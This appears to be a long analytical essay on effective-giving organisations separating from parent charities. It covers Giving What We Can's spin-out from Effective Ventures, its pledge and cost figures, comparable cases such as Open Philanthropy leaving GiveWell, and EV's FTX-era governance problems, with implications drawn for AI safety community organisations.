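In December 2023 Giving What We Can announced that it would leave Effective Ventures (EV), which by then housed more than ten initiatives working on a broad range of issues. It said it wanted an organisational structure and governance that better fitted its mission, and to manage its own legal and reputational risks. It also hoped to make its operations and governance clearer to outsiders and to have more control over its operating costs.

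Freeman's appointment had not solved these problems, because the same trustees were still responsible for Giving What We Can and every other project in EV. They had to consider the interests of the whole charity, while a separate board could focus on effective giving. Sharing a legal entity also exposed Giving What We Can to trouble that began elsewhere. EV was still dealing with the consequences of FTX's collapse, although Giving What We Can did not mention FTX in its announcement and wrote that it had been considering independence for quite some time. In 2016 a commenter on the merger had already warned that if CEA discredited itself, for example by recommending a controversial policy, other EA organisations might suffer too.

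The move took a lot of paperwork, partly because Giving What We Can accepts donations in several countries with different tax rules. It had already registered a charity in the United States, Giving What We Can USA Inc., had begun the process in the United Kingdom and Canada, and was recruiting people for new governance and advisory boards. EV would transfer the brand, website, databases, files and contracts to the new charities. Giving What We Can's donation platform collects money for other organisations' projects and funds. Each of these had to become a programme of the new charity in a given country before the platform could switch over there.

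Giving What We Can expected most of this to take 12 months but finished in about nine, on 31 August 2024, although the Canadian entity was still awaiting charitable status. That day, Giving What We Can (2024) listed the benefits it had begun to notice: governance closer to its mission, clearer internal processes, more control over costs, and faster processing of some donations, including bank transfers, shares and cryptocurrency.

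The organisation published this account itself on the day it became independent, so it is weak evidence. The point about donations is the most persuasive, since it is specific and donors could notice the difference. The list does not mention legal and reputational risk, which is unsurprising because protection from a lawsuit against a former sister project is hard to notice until someone files one.

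### Pledges and spending

The table shows the figures around each change. CEA published those for 2019 and 2020. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield 2025) gives the later figures up to 2024, with spending in 2024 dollars. For 2025, the number of pledges comes from Klijnstra, a staff member, and the cost from Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*. The last column divides spending by new pledges, which is a rough measure because the money also pays for the donation platform and research.

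| Period | Arrangement | New 10% Pledges | Spending | Spending per new pledge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Managed by CEA | 528 | Part of CEA's spending | Unknown | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2020 | Own director from July | 623 by October | $61,000 for the year | Not comparable | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2020–2022, yearly average | Own management for most of the period, shared legal entity | About 1,200 | $760,000 | About $600 | Whitfield |
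| 2023 | Own management, shared legal entity | About 600 | $2.06 million | About $3,400 | Whitfield |
| 2024 | Spin-out completed in August | About 900 | $1.87 million | About $2,100 | Whitfield |
| 2025 | Independent | 1,080 | $2.3 million | About $2,100 | Klijnstra; Giving What We Can |

For 2026, Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) sets a target of roughly 1,500 new pledges.

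In 2023, Giving What We Can had its own management and $2 million to spend, yet it signed up only slightly more people than in 2019, when CEA was giving it little attention. It had done much better in the years just before 2023 under the same management, so something other than management must have mattered a great deal.

Many pledgers stop recording donations over time. Whitfield found that 59 per cent record a donation in their first year, but only about 30 per cent do so five years after pledging. Some of the others may still be giving, since members do not have to report their donations, but surveys found no strong evidence that most of them are.

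### Money moved

Members recorded more than $20 million of donations in 2019. Giving What We Can's *10,000 pledgers and the impact of strategic giving* (2025) reports that pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024. Donations from everybody else hardly changed, at $21.6 million a year in 2020–2022 and $21.7 million in 2023–2024. Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together* (2025) gives a total of $80 million for 2024, but this is less comparable with the 2019 figure because it includes people who use the donation platform without having taken a pledge.

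In 2023, staff discovered that the records of one very large recurring donation, running from 2014 to 2023, were wrong by $96 million in total. Giving What We Can has since corrected the records, but CEA published the 2019 figure before staff found the mistake, so that figure may be too high.

Running totals are even harder to use. Giving What We Can reported total donations of over $250 million at its fifteenth anniversary in 2024 and more than $500 million in February 2026. Donations of about $80 million a year could not account for that increase, so the two totals probably count different groups of people.

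### The giving multiplier

Giving What We Can summarises its results in a "giving multiplier", the amount it causes people to give to highly effective charities for each dollar it spends. For 2023–2024, Whitfield estimated that the organisation had caused $20.4 million of giving through pledges and $7.0 million through other donations. He subtracted $3.9 million for what the staff might have donated if they had worked elsewhere, which left $23.5 million. Giving What We Can had spent $3.9 million, so the multiplier was 6.

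The pledge part of this depends on estimating what one new pledge is worth. Whitfield started with the donations that an average pledger will record before retirement, about $53,000 after counting future gifts for less than present ones. He then made three adjustments:

$53,445 × 1.14 × 0.77 × 0.33 ≈ $15,000

The first adds donations that people make but do not record. The second keeps only the share that goes to highly effective charities. The third keeps only the share that would not have been given without Giving What We Can. This third adjustment makes by far the biggest difference, and it rests on surveys of pledgers, who may not know what they would otherwise have done. With the most sceptical choice for every assumption, the multiplier falls from 6 to 0.9.

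The sharp fall from the 2020–2022 multiplier of 30 is partly due to changes in method. The earlier evaluation assumed that an average pledger's donations stay level over time, while the later one allowed for people dropping out, which reduced the value of a pledge by around 35 per cent. The later evaluation also excluded more gifts from very large donors, because there was little evidence that Giving What We Can had influenced them. Higher spending also made a large difference. Whitfield calculates that the multiplier for 2023–2024 would have been roughly 17 if costs had stayed at $760,000 a year.

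Giving What We Can estimates that its $2.3 million of spending in 2025 produced $16 million of value, a multiplier of 7. The number of new pledges grew by 24 per cent, and the pledge donations it caused to go to high-impact charities grew by 35 per cent.

A lower multiplier is not necessarily a bad sign. When the 2025 results appeared on the EA Forum, Vasco Grilo argued that an organisation should keep expanding until its last dollar produces only about one dollar of benefit. Whitfield (2026), in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, agreed that a multiplier of 30 probably means good opportunities are going unused. Whitfield still aims for at least 5, partly because the calculation treats every "effective" charity as equally good, which few donors would accept.

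### Whether the spin-out affected growth

The pledge figures can support a case for or against the spin-out, depending on the starting year. Giving What We Can attracted about 1,200 new pledgers a year inside EV in 2020–2022, but only 1,080 in 2025, at three times the cost. The 2025 figure was still 80 per cent higher than the one for 2023.

The dates count against the critic's version, because the fall came in 2023 and Giving What We Can did not announce the spin-out until that December. Preparations for the spin-out may have distracted the staff before then, but Whitfield blames slower growth in EA as a whole and Giving What We Can's decision not to make pledges its main focus until early 2024.

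The supporter's version has a similar problem. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2025 strategy* (2025) attributes the new focus on pledges to the previous impact evaluation. Giving What We Can had adopted that focus by early 2024, while it was still legally part of EV, so it evidently did not need to be a separate charity to make that decision. About two-thirds of 2024 had also passed before the spin-out was complete.

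Other changes around the same time might have affected the number of pledges. Freeman left, as he explained in *Stepping down from GWWC*, and Sjir Hoeijmakers was chief executive by August 2025. During 2025 the core staff grew from 10 to 16, and Giving What We Can retired ten initiatives to concentrate on its main goal.

Giving What We Can gained 1,080 pledgers in 2025, but we don't know how many it would have gained if it had stayed in EV and still hired six more people and put pledges first. It might have gained 1,000 or 1,200, so the spin-out could have raised or lowered the number. The other organisations in EV did quite different work, so they don't offer a close comparison. Organisations with ambitious plans are also more likely to want independence. Giving What We Can mentioned such plans when it announced the move, and it might have grown even if it had stayed.

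The effect on costs is a little clearer. Whitfield reports significant one-off costs from the spin-out and higher payments to EV for operations before it was complete. Total spending rose again in 2025, but Giving What We Can was also hiring, so the total is weak evidence of whether administration became cheaper.

### Its link with effective altruism today

Giving What We Can now describes its work mainly as "effective giving". The phrase "effective altruism" does not appear in its 2026 strategy, where EA comes up only in the names of the movement's conferences. But the organisation has not disowned the connection. When it announced the spin-out, it described itself as one of the first initiatives to foster what would soon be called effective altruism. Its four reasons for the spin-out did not include distancing itself from the EA name, although "reputational risks" could be read that way.

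It also still relies on EA to find new members. In 2025 about 30 per cent of new pledges, from over 300 people, came through stalls at EA Global and EAGx conferences and partnerships with other organisations. If slower growth in EA helped cause the fall in pledges in 2023, as Whitfield believes, being a separate charity would not have prevented it.

Giving What We Can and the EA community benefit each other. *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)* lists improving and growing the EA community among the charity's indirect effects, but does not measure this.

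Giving What We Can is now looking for members in new places. In 2026 it is trying stalls at other events, such as the Sentient Futures Summit, and partnerships with public figures such as the musician José González. It is also putting some of its videos on a separate channel under another name, although its own name is well established. Klijnstra explained that the separate channel allows slightly freer language than staff would be comfortable with on the main one, and that people tend to follow individual people.

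### How far the case applies to AI safety

Giving What We Can is older than the charity it left. It had its own name and members from 2009, ran itself until 2016 and regained its own management in 2020. Its separate legal entity was probably the only new part of its independence. When it left, it had nearly 10,000 pledgers and a working donation platform.

An AI safety organisation that took over CEA's work in the field would have much less to build on than Giving What We Can did. People who attend an EA conference to discuss AI safety have not joined a group that could separate from CEA. The new organisation would have to build its own reputation and find steady funding, which AI Safety Support never managed to do. Giving What We Can still depends on funders, but it has a possible source of income in the voluntary tips donors can add on its platform.

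Giving What We Can also differs from a "CEA for AI safety" in what it does. It supports many causes, including AI safety, but concentrates on one activity, giving. CEA cited this focus as a difference from its other projects when it decided to let Giving What We Can run itself. A "CEA for AI safety" would do what CEA does, but for one cause, and CEA already has people who know how to do that work. The new organisation would therefore probably lose more by giving up shared staff than Giving What We Can did.

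The years under CEA's management are more relevant. CEA valued Giving What We Can but neglected it for about four years, because the person in charge had another full-time job and the technical staff had other projects. This supports Nash's argument that work tends to go badly when it is nobody's first priority. An AI safety programme inside a general EA organisation could be neglected just as easily. Hiring a full-time director made a visible difference within months, four years before the legal separation. For an AI safety project in the same position, hiring its own director may be a cheaper first step than setting up a new charity.

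Giving What We Can has also become, for effective giving, something like the coordinating body that Nash wanted for AI safety. It hosts an annual Effective Giving Summit, and *GWWC's effective giving ecosystem strategy 2026–27* commits it to an annual survey and to keeping shared figures on donors and money moved. In 2023, before it left EV, it was already planning to support other effective giving organisations.

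## Other separations in effective giving

Giving What We Can helped to start another charity, The Life You Can Save, twelve years before becoming a separate charity itself. The Life You Can Save is named after a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and raises money for charities that work on extreme poverty.

### The Life You Can Save

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, Giving What We Can incubated The Life You Can Save in 2012 and later spun it off. But The Life You Can Save's *About us* dates its founding to 2013 and names Singer and Charlie Bresler, a former business executive, as the founders.

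Holly Morgan's recollections help to reconcile the two. Morgan, who managed Giving What We Can's local chapters, describes taking over the project in the summer of 2012 in The Life You Can Save's *I just want everyone to be happy*. Matt Wage, a friend who had also worked with Giving What We Can, had been trying to set up the organisation but was about to start a full-time job. By the time the new website launched, Morgan and Bresler were running the organisation together. "Incubation" seems to have meant largely that people from Giving What We Can did much of the early work.

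The new organisation had its own name and directors, and a less demanding pledge. Giving What We Can asked for at least 10 per cent of a person's income, while EA Forum's *The Life You Can Save* describes a pledge of 1 per cent. By June 2015, 17,856 people had taken the 1 per cent pledge, compared with about 10,000 who had signed up to Giving What We Can a decade later. But Bresler, asked about the number by Gunther (2015) in *The life you can save*, said that pledges were "not our primary metric". He cared more about growing the website's audience and raising money for the recommended charities.

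The two organisations continued to share ideas and, at first, a public identity. In *Launch of new website and TED talk*, Morgan and Bresler opened the new blog with Singer's talk on effective altruism and presented The Life You Can Save as part of the movement, alongside 80,000 Hours. That link is less visible now. The Life You Can Save's *2025 Annual Report* does not use the phrase "effective altruism", although the organisation still promotes giving based on evidence and cost-effectiveness. It moved $24.1 million to its recommended charities in 2025, up from just over $18 million in 2020.

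The Life You Can Save separated easily because it left before it had many staff, donors or contracts. Giving What We Can had to move all of these when it left Effective Ventures.

### GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project

The Open Philanthropy Project was a much larger operation when it left GiveWell in June 2017. It had begun in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a research arm that could consider any kind of giving opportunity. It worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and took its new name in 2014.

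*The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017) explains that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had different criteria and processes. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them to donors of all sizes. Open Philanthropy advised a few very rich donors and looked for important, neglected problems, often accepting more uncertainty for a chance of a large success. By 2016 most staff worked entirely or almost entirely on one project or the other. Karnofsky wrote that if the two groups had met for the first time in 2017, they would not have chosen to merge.

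Sharing a brand also caused trouble for both organisations, because they needed different reputations to do their work. There had been no scandal, but some people misunderstood what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund because they associated GiveWell with heavily evidence-backed giving. GiveWell was known for thorough and fairly uncontroversial work, and Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants might have damaged that reputation. Karnofsky wanted people to be able to support one without supporting the other.

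GiveWell remained a charity, while Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company. As a result, nobody could claim a tax deduction for funding Open Philanthropy's running costs, but its staff had more freedom to recommend investments, advocacy groups without full charitable status and possibly political donations.

GiveWell was selling the project to a company run by its own directors, so it had to make sure the price was not too low. According to GiveWell's announcement, the board excluded Tuna, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's other co-founder, from discussions and votes on the sale because all three expected to have roles at the new company. Four other directors negotiated the terms, with advice from outside lawyers and a valuation firm. On 25 April 2017 the directors without a conflict of interest voted unanimously for the separation. The company paid $2.65 million for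 Open Philanthropy's assets, including its intellectual property. GiveWell usually published recordings of its board meetings, but these talks were confidential, so it released detailed minutes instead.

Fifteen employees, including Karnofsky, moved to the new company. Hassenfeld became GiveWell's only executive director but still spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on Open Philanthropy, and about nine other GiveWell employees did some work for it. They recorded their hours so that each organisation would pay its share. The two organisations planned to keep sharing an office at least until the lease ended in March 2019. Tuna and Karnofsky stayed on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld joined the board of the new company.

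They also kept their main donor. Good Ventures had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's work and was a major supporter of GiveWell, and it expected to continue funding both. Karnofsky wrote that the two would have "fully separate finances", but only their accounts were separate, and both still relied on Good Ventures for money. If Moskovitz and Tuna had lost interest in this kind of giving in 2018, both organisations would have been in difficulty.

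GiveWell now raises a great deal of money from other donors. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that it moved about $490 million in 2025, up from about $200 million a year since 2021, and confirmed in reply to a reader that the 2025 figure excludes money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* gives a higher figure of $616 million raised between February 2025 and January 2026, calculated on a different basis. The split did not prevent GiveWell from building a large base of donors, but it shouldn't be credited for this growth, which came eight years later and in the same year as deep cuts to foreign aid.

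### National organisations

Tax law gives effective-giving organisations a reason to set up separate charities in different countries. A German donor may not get a tax deduction for giving directly to a malaria charity abroad. The donor can instead give to a German charity, which issues a tax receipt and passes the money on, a service called regranting.

Effektiv Spenden, whose name means roughly "donate effectively", has operated in Germany since April 2019. Sebastian Schwiecker founded it in close coordination with the Effective Altruism Foundation, a German and Swiss organisation that wanted to do less community building. According to the *effektiv-spenden.org 2019 year in review*, the founders thought that many more people would donate effectively than would become committed effective altruists, so they gave the organisation its own brand. The website used emotive pictures, offered a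 few widely popular causes and mentioned EA only on its FAQ page. Staff also sought coverage on television, radio and in newspapers.

A survey answered by 45 per cent of the first year's donors gave this idea some support. About half of the respondents rated their knowledge of EA at 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, where 1 meant never having heard of it, so Effektiv Spenden had evidently reached people outside the movement. Nobody ran the same campaign under the EA name, so the survey cannot show how many of them that name would have put off.

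Effektiv Spenden was less separate from EA behind the scenes. It took its first charity recommendations from GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators, Founders Pledge and Let's Fund. It also worked on a redesign of effektiveraltruismus.de, the main German-language website about EA. In *Effektiv Spenden*, Schwiecker and Schulze (2022) told potential funders that the organisation could significantly support the growth of the EA community in German-speaking countries. In *Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, Ludwig objected that the website was run by a donation platform rather than by EA Germany, the national community organisation. The site later changed hands.

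Most of the other large national organisations also chose names that refer to giving or aid rather than to EA. Moore's list includes Doneer Effectief in the Netherlands, Gi Effektivt in Norway, Ge Effektivt in Sweden and Ayuda Efectiva in Spain. EA Australia and EA New Zealand have kept the EA name, and each still moved more than $1 million in 2025. The effect of a name is hard to judge from this comparison because the countries differ in size, wealth and tax rules, and the organisations differ in age.

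A national organisation can be legally independent and still depend on research done elsewhere. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Winding up our partnership with Unlimit Health* explains why the organisation stopped collecting donations for Unlimit Health, a charity it had supported for nine years. One reason was that GiveWell no longer included any deworming programmes among its top charities. GiveWell and Giving What We Can had recommended the charity in 2011, when it was called the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative.

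The national organisations also share funders. They need some donors to fund the fundraising itself, because money raised for causes such as malaria nets does not pay their staff. EA Forum's *Effektiv-Spenden.org* records that the group had received nearly $250,000 from EA Funds by July 2022 and that Open Philanthropy recommended a $2.12 million grant to it that November. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists Effektiv Spenden. According to Moore, Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of such organisations' running costs, with a budget of about $7 million a year for effective-giving groups. Meta Charity Funders, a donor circle, supports many of the smaller ones. Moore had warned earlier, in *Why you should allocate more of your donation budget*, that many of these groups were short of money or relied on too few sources.

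They have no parent organisation to coordinate them. Giving What We Can does some of this work, including the annual summit, and has helped Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains charity founders, to start new groups. After the 2026 summit, it considered either expanding this role, perhaps by spinning out a dedicated coordinating body, or giving it up. It settled on a limited role because it wanted to concentrate on its own strategy and did not think there was enough work to justify a new organisation. It would reconsider if, for example, it had to evaluate one of its own funders. The European fundraising groups are looking into holding their own meeting.

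This arrangement differs from Nash's proposal for AI safety because the coordinator's first priority is something else. It seems to work for a small set of tasks. However, more than 70 organisations now direct money this way, and Giving What We Can itself lists work that nobody has taken on, such as recruiting staff for the field and agreeing on shared standards.

### Services that closed

Effektiv Spenden grew partly out of a regranting service that its founding partner, the Effective Altruism Foundation, gave up. The foundation had offered the service since 2014, first in Switzerland and later in Germany and the Netherlands, without charging donors. It processed over 28,000 donations worth more than €19 million for almost 50 organisations.

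By that measure the service was a success, but the foundation's priorities moved to research on preventing suffering in the long-term future. Effective Altruism Foundation's *Effektiv Spenden takes over EAF's donation regranting service* (2020) reports that staff kept the service reliable but gave it fewer resources and did not expand it. The foundation stopped accepting donations from Germany for other charities at the end of 2020, and from Switzerland a year later. Donors who wanted to continue their regular gifts had to set them up again with Effektiv Spenden.

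The service closed because it no longer fitted its parent's work, and its users moved to an organisation that put donations first. Giving What We Can suffered under CEA for a similar reason, but this service's parent handed the work over.

The transfer also makes Effektiv Spenden's growth a little harder to interpret. Effektiv Spenden expected the transfer to add more than €1 million a year in donations, nearly all of which people would have given anyway. But it raised nearly €19 million in 2021, so inherited donations can explain only a small part of its growth. The foundation also helped by supporting a new Swiss entity. Effektiv Spenden reported that 48 per cent of its 2021 donations came from Switzerland, largely because of major donors.

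Giving What We Can decided to give up its Canadian entity before the entity had gained charitable status. It had set the entity up during its own spin-out so that Canadians could claim tax relief when they used the donation platform. Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* explains that the strategy had since shifted towards pledges worldwide and its two largest markets, the United States and the United Kingdom. Canadians could also give through other organisations. Its remaining options were to close the entity, hand it over or leave it dormant. A new legal entity needs upkeep for as long as it exists, and its founders may no longer need it after a year or two.

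Effektiv Spenden is also much larger than the typical effective giving organisation. Moore counts about $64 million raised by national organisations in 2025, about $35 million of it by Effektiv Spenden. Across effective giving, only about 24 organisations are known to have moved more than $1 million that year.

### Money raised per unit spent

Several of these organisations publish a ratio of money raised to money spent. Each calculated its own, and they used different methods.

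| Organisation | Period | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Life You Can Save | 2025 | 9.19 | All donations processed or influenced, divided by running costs |
| Effektiv Spenden | 2019 | 1.8 | Estimated extra donations, divided by running costs; range 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Effektiv Spenden | 2020–2022 | 40.8 | All donations received, divided by running costs |
| Effektiv Spenden | 2020–2022 | 13.0 | The same, but counting only donations that would not have happened otherwise |

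The last two rows describe the same work over the same three years. Effektiv Spenden lowered the ratio from 40.8 to 13.0 by using donor surveys to estimate how much donors would have given to effective charities if it had never existed. This adjustment removes about two-thirds of the money. Effektiv Spenden's more conservative assumptions give a ratio of 7.5. It called this an initial, shallow analysis and acknowledged that such surveys have many limitations.

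The Life You Can Save makes no such deduction. If the same share of its donations would have happened anyway, its ratio would fall from about 9 to about 3, though its donors may well be different. It is also unclear which period its figure covers. The annual report gives 9.19 as the ratio for 2023 to 2025, but dividing 2025 donations by 2025 costs also gives 9.19, and the same calculation for 2024 gives 11.1.

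Organisations have some choice in what they count as money moved. *Money Moved 2025* (2026) includes about $1.5 million that donors gave directly to recommended charities and said The Life You Can Save had influenced. It leaves out gifts made through GiveWell, even where The Life You Can Save believes it influenced the donor, because GiveWell probably played a major part in the decision. Without cautious rules like this, two organisations can each claim the whole of a gift they both encouraged, and adding their totals would count it twice.

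Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our Latest Influenced-Giving Metrics* uses another method, reporting $6.05 in donations for every dollar spent on evaluating and recommending charities. The organisation influenced at least $12.3 million in its 2024–2025 financial year, and it estimates that its recommended charities would not have received $6.4 million of this without it. Some of that $6.4 million might still have gone to other animal charities.

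For these reasons the ratios are a poor way to rank the organisations. They are more useful for following one organisation over time, if it keeps the same method. Even then, a ratio can fall because of a deliberate choice. Effektiv Spenden's adjusted ratio fell from 17.9 for 2019–2021 to 13.0 for 2020–2022 because it hired more staff to grow. The Life You Can Save prefers to judge itself by the amount raised minus costs. It points out that an organisation that spends $1 to raise $100 has a far better ratio than one that spends $10 million to raise $90 million, but does very little for people in poverty.

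### Why donations make separation easier

Despite their faults, these figures help a new organisation make its case. A donation platform can record the date, size and destination of every gift, and can ask the donor a few questions at the time. In its first nine months, Effektiv Spenden raised about €359,000 and spent less than €60,000. A funder who knew nothing about its founder could question the assumptions behind those two numbers and decide whether to fund another year, without relying on the reputation of a parent organisation.

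A fundraising organisation's count of the donations it prompts is never complete. A reader of *OFTW early results from new growth strategy*, a post about the fundraising group One for the World, pointed out that someone might hear about effective giving at one of its events but take a pledge with Giving What We Can. One for the World would have no record of this. Such gaps can cost an organisation funding if funders compare it with others on recorded donations alone.

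An AI safety community organisation has a harder time showing its impact. It can count the people who attend a conference or finish a course, and ask whether they would have entered the field anyway, much as Effektiv Spenden asks its donors. But it must also show that those people go on to do useful work, which may take years to become clear. Donation platforms avoid much of this problem by sending money to charities that GiveWell or another evaluator has already assessed. According to Moore, Founders Pledge is the only such charity evaluator for risks from AI, although several grant-makers work in the area. With so few outside assessments, donors have more reason to watch what the main funds do, as AI Safety Support found when one fund's delay put off another donor.

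## Effective Ventures: one legal entity for many projects

When Giving What We Can left Effective Ventures (EV) in August 2024, EV's other projects were preparing to leave too. EV had decided to stop hosting projects after the collapse of one donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, caused more than a year of trouble for all of them. The projects included an AI governance research group, a careers service and a fellowship for teenagers, and some had no EA branding.

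### From two projects to about a dozen

After 2011 the umbrella charity, then still called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), expanded beyond its first two projects, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. It started to run conferences, support local groups and look after an online forum. People used "CEA" both for the new community organisation that did this work within the charity, as in "CEA runs EA Global", and for the whole charity, as in "80,000 Hours is part of CEA".

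More projects joined because the umbrella had administrators who could serve them. This team, later called EV Ops, began inside the community organisation and soon supported 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, EA Funds and the Forethought Foundation, a research group. It separated from the community organisation at the end of 2021 and spent the next nine months focused on supporting more organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, the magazine Asterisk, and Non-Trivial, a fellowship for teenagers. By November 2022 EV housed about a dozen projects.

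The umbrella organisation changed its name in September 2022, but the announcement did not explain the change very clearly, so the confusion continued. That winter, EA Forum users argued about who was responsible for buying Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford intended for residential workshops. One argued, correctly as far as the law was concerned, that "CEA bought it" and "EV bought it" meant the same thing, because a single board answered for everything. Another pointed out that in practice each project's leader had about as much independence as a chief executive, and argued that it therefore made little sense to think worse of CEA's managers for a decision made in a different project.

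Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* gives figures for the British half of EV.

| Year to June | Income | Spending | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £18.7 million | £14.1 million | 29 |
| 2022 | £140.6 million | £79.2 million | 49 |
| 2023 | £62.0 million | £58.3 million | 102 |
| 2024 | £31.7 million | £35.3 million | 109 |
| 2025 | £12.1 million | £37.5 million | 68 |

In the year before FTX collapsed, the charity gained 20 employees and its income grew more than sevenfold. Its only in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered every project that operated in Britain.

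### What the projects shared

EV consisted of two charities, EV UK and EV US, so that projects could hire staff and accept tax-deductible donations in both countries. Until December 2022, EV UK was the sole member of EV US, which is roughly like being a company's only shareholder. Each charity had one board for all its projects. The trustees spent more time on EV than trustees usually spend on a charity, but less on each project than a separate board would have. Neither charity had a chief executive, so any decision that affected several projects went to the boards.

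The operations team handled payroll, visas, accounts, offices and data protection. Project leaders chose their own programmes and staff. The money they raised legally belonged to EV, although donors could restrict a gift to a particular purpose. At the end of June 2025, about two-thirds of EV UK's funds were restricted, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025).

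GovAI was in a similar position to Northgate, the invented fellowship in the first section. GovAI did not consider itself part of the EA movement, but a lawsuit over an incident at an EA conference would have been against the charity that employed GovAI's researchers.

Sharing a board also created conflicts of interest. Giving What We Can recommended funds managed by EA Funds and Longview, which belonged to the same charity as it did. It disclosed this on its website, but on a different page from the recommendations. One critic who had missed the notice wanted it to be more prominent.

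### How FTX's collapse reached every project

FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Two of EV UK's five trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. Both withdrew from decisions about FTX, which left three trustees to handle the crisis.

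FTX's collapse immediately left a shortfall in EV's budget. EV had expected millions more from FTX over the following years, and some projects had already spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid. In practice, these projects had been spending EV's general funds, which nobody had assigned to them. They ran down reserves that all of EV's projects shared, whereas an independent charity would have run down its own. EV also had no clear process for dealing with a project that ran out of money.

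EV also risked losing money it had already received, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover recent payments, including donations, to repay its creditors. EV UK told the regulator that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. Its trustees set this money aside and obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. This defence protects people who have to deal with money that may be the proceeds of crime.

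The matter took thirteen months to settle. In December 2023 Zachary Robinson, who had become interim chief executive of EV US that January, announced in *EV updates* (2023) that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) puts EV UK's share at $4,246,503, so EV US must have paid about $22.5 million, or 84 per cent. A commenter on the announcement calculated that the 2022 payments made up about 90 per cent of all the money EV had received from FTX. EV kept the rest, which dated from 2018 and 2019.

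Robinson also said that every dollar of the settlement had come either from FTX or from a donor who knew about this use and supported it. So someone who gave to Giving What We Can in 2023 did not end up paying for FTX's grants to a different project. But EV could not have promised this at the start of 2023, when it did not know how much the estate would demand.

EV also commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. According to Robinson, the firm held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of files and messages, and found nothing to suggest that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. The former federal prosecutor who led the investigation confirmed this publicly. The investigation and related legal work cost more than $750,000. EV did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege (the protection that keeps communications with lawyers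 out of court), so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The published finding also does not settle whether EV's leaders should have been more suspicious of FTX.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022 and closed it on 22 May 2024. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX's collapse and had complied with their legal duties to protect the charity's money. It found no evidence that anyone had failed to manage a conflict of interest over FTX's money or had acted against the charity's interests.

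The Commission was more critical of how EV UK had operated before the crisis. It was not always clear whether the two trustees with roles at FTX were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022. The charity had financial policies, but staff did not follow them or regularly review them as income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. EV UK's accounts for the year to June 2022 were 159 days late, according to the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns Effective Ventures Foundation*, though they were due in the middle of the crisis. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the outcome as a finding of no wrongdoing, which is fair to the trustees who handled the collapse, but the inquiry also found these weaknesses in the charity they ran.

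The inquiry also came to cover a safeguarding incident that EV UK reported in February 2023. The incident involved one of the charity's trustees and happened before that person joined the board. The trustee resigned. EV's own investigation found no wider pattern, and the Commission advised the charity on strengthening its safeguarding policies. All of EV UK's projects had to operate under the inquiry, including those with no connection to FTX or the trustee.

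### Silence and new boards

In November and December 2022, staff and trustees throughout EV needed central approval before saying anything in public about FTX. EV relaxed the rule in late December and again in February 2023, after which only comments on EV's relationship with FTX or its legal structure needed approval.

This rule followed from the shared liability. CEA and MacAskill had reasons to speak publicly about FTX, and MacAskill tried several times to publish something. Other projects had nothing to gain from such statements, but the estate's lawyers could have used a careless one against the whole charity. Legal privilege also works differently in Britain and the United States, so staff had to consider whether passing legal advice between the British and American charities would weaken its protection.

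Robinson is unsure whether the policy was a mistake. It may have prevented undeserved lawsuits, but he thinks it seriously damaged the EA community's understanding of what had happened and its trust in EV. He has admitted that managers were fairly confident the policy was too strict but kept putting off a proper revision because they had more urgent work.

EV UK appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive in November 2022, two months before EV US appointed Robinson. Even with chief executives in place, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. Everyone who had been on either board when FTX collapsed eventually left. Some were exhausted or wanted to do other work, some disagreed with EV's leadership, and some could not contribute much because they had recused themselves from FTX matters. EV UK's three current trustees joined between May 2023 and March 2024, so all its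 projects were under a new board within about sixteen months of the collapse.

EV also began to check the background of anyone who had given or seemed likely to give more than $50,000, and kept a central list of people whose money it would refuse. At least one project decided not to approach a donor as a result. This was sensible for a shared charity, because one project's bad donor could harm the other projects. But it meant that a project could not decide for itself which donors to accept.

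### How much of the damage came from sharing

Some of these problems would have happened anyway. AI Safety Support had its own legal entity and still lost the Future Fund as a donor. The estate could also have pursued separate charities for the grants they had received.

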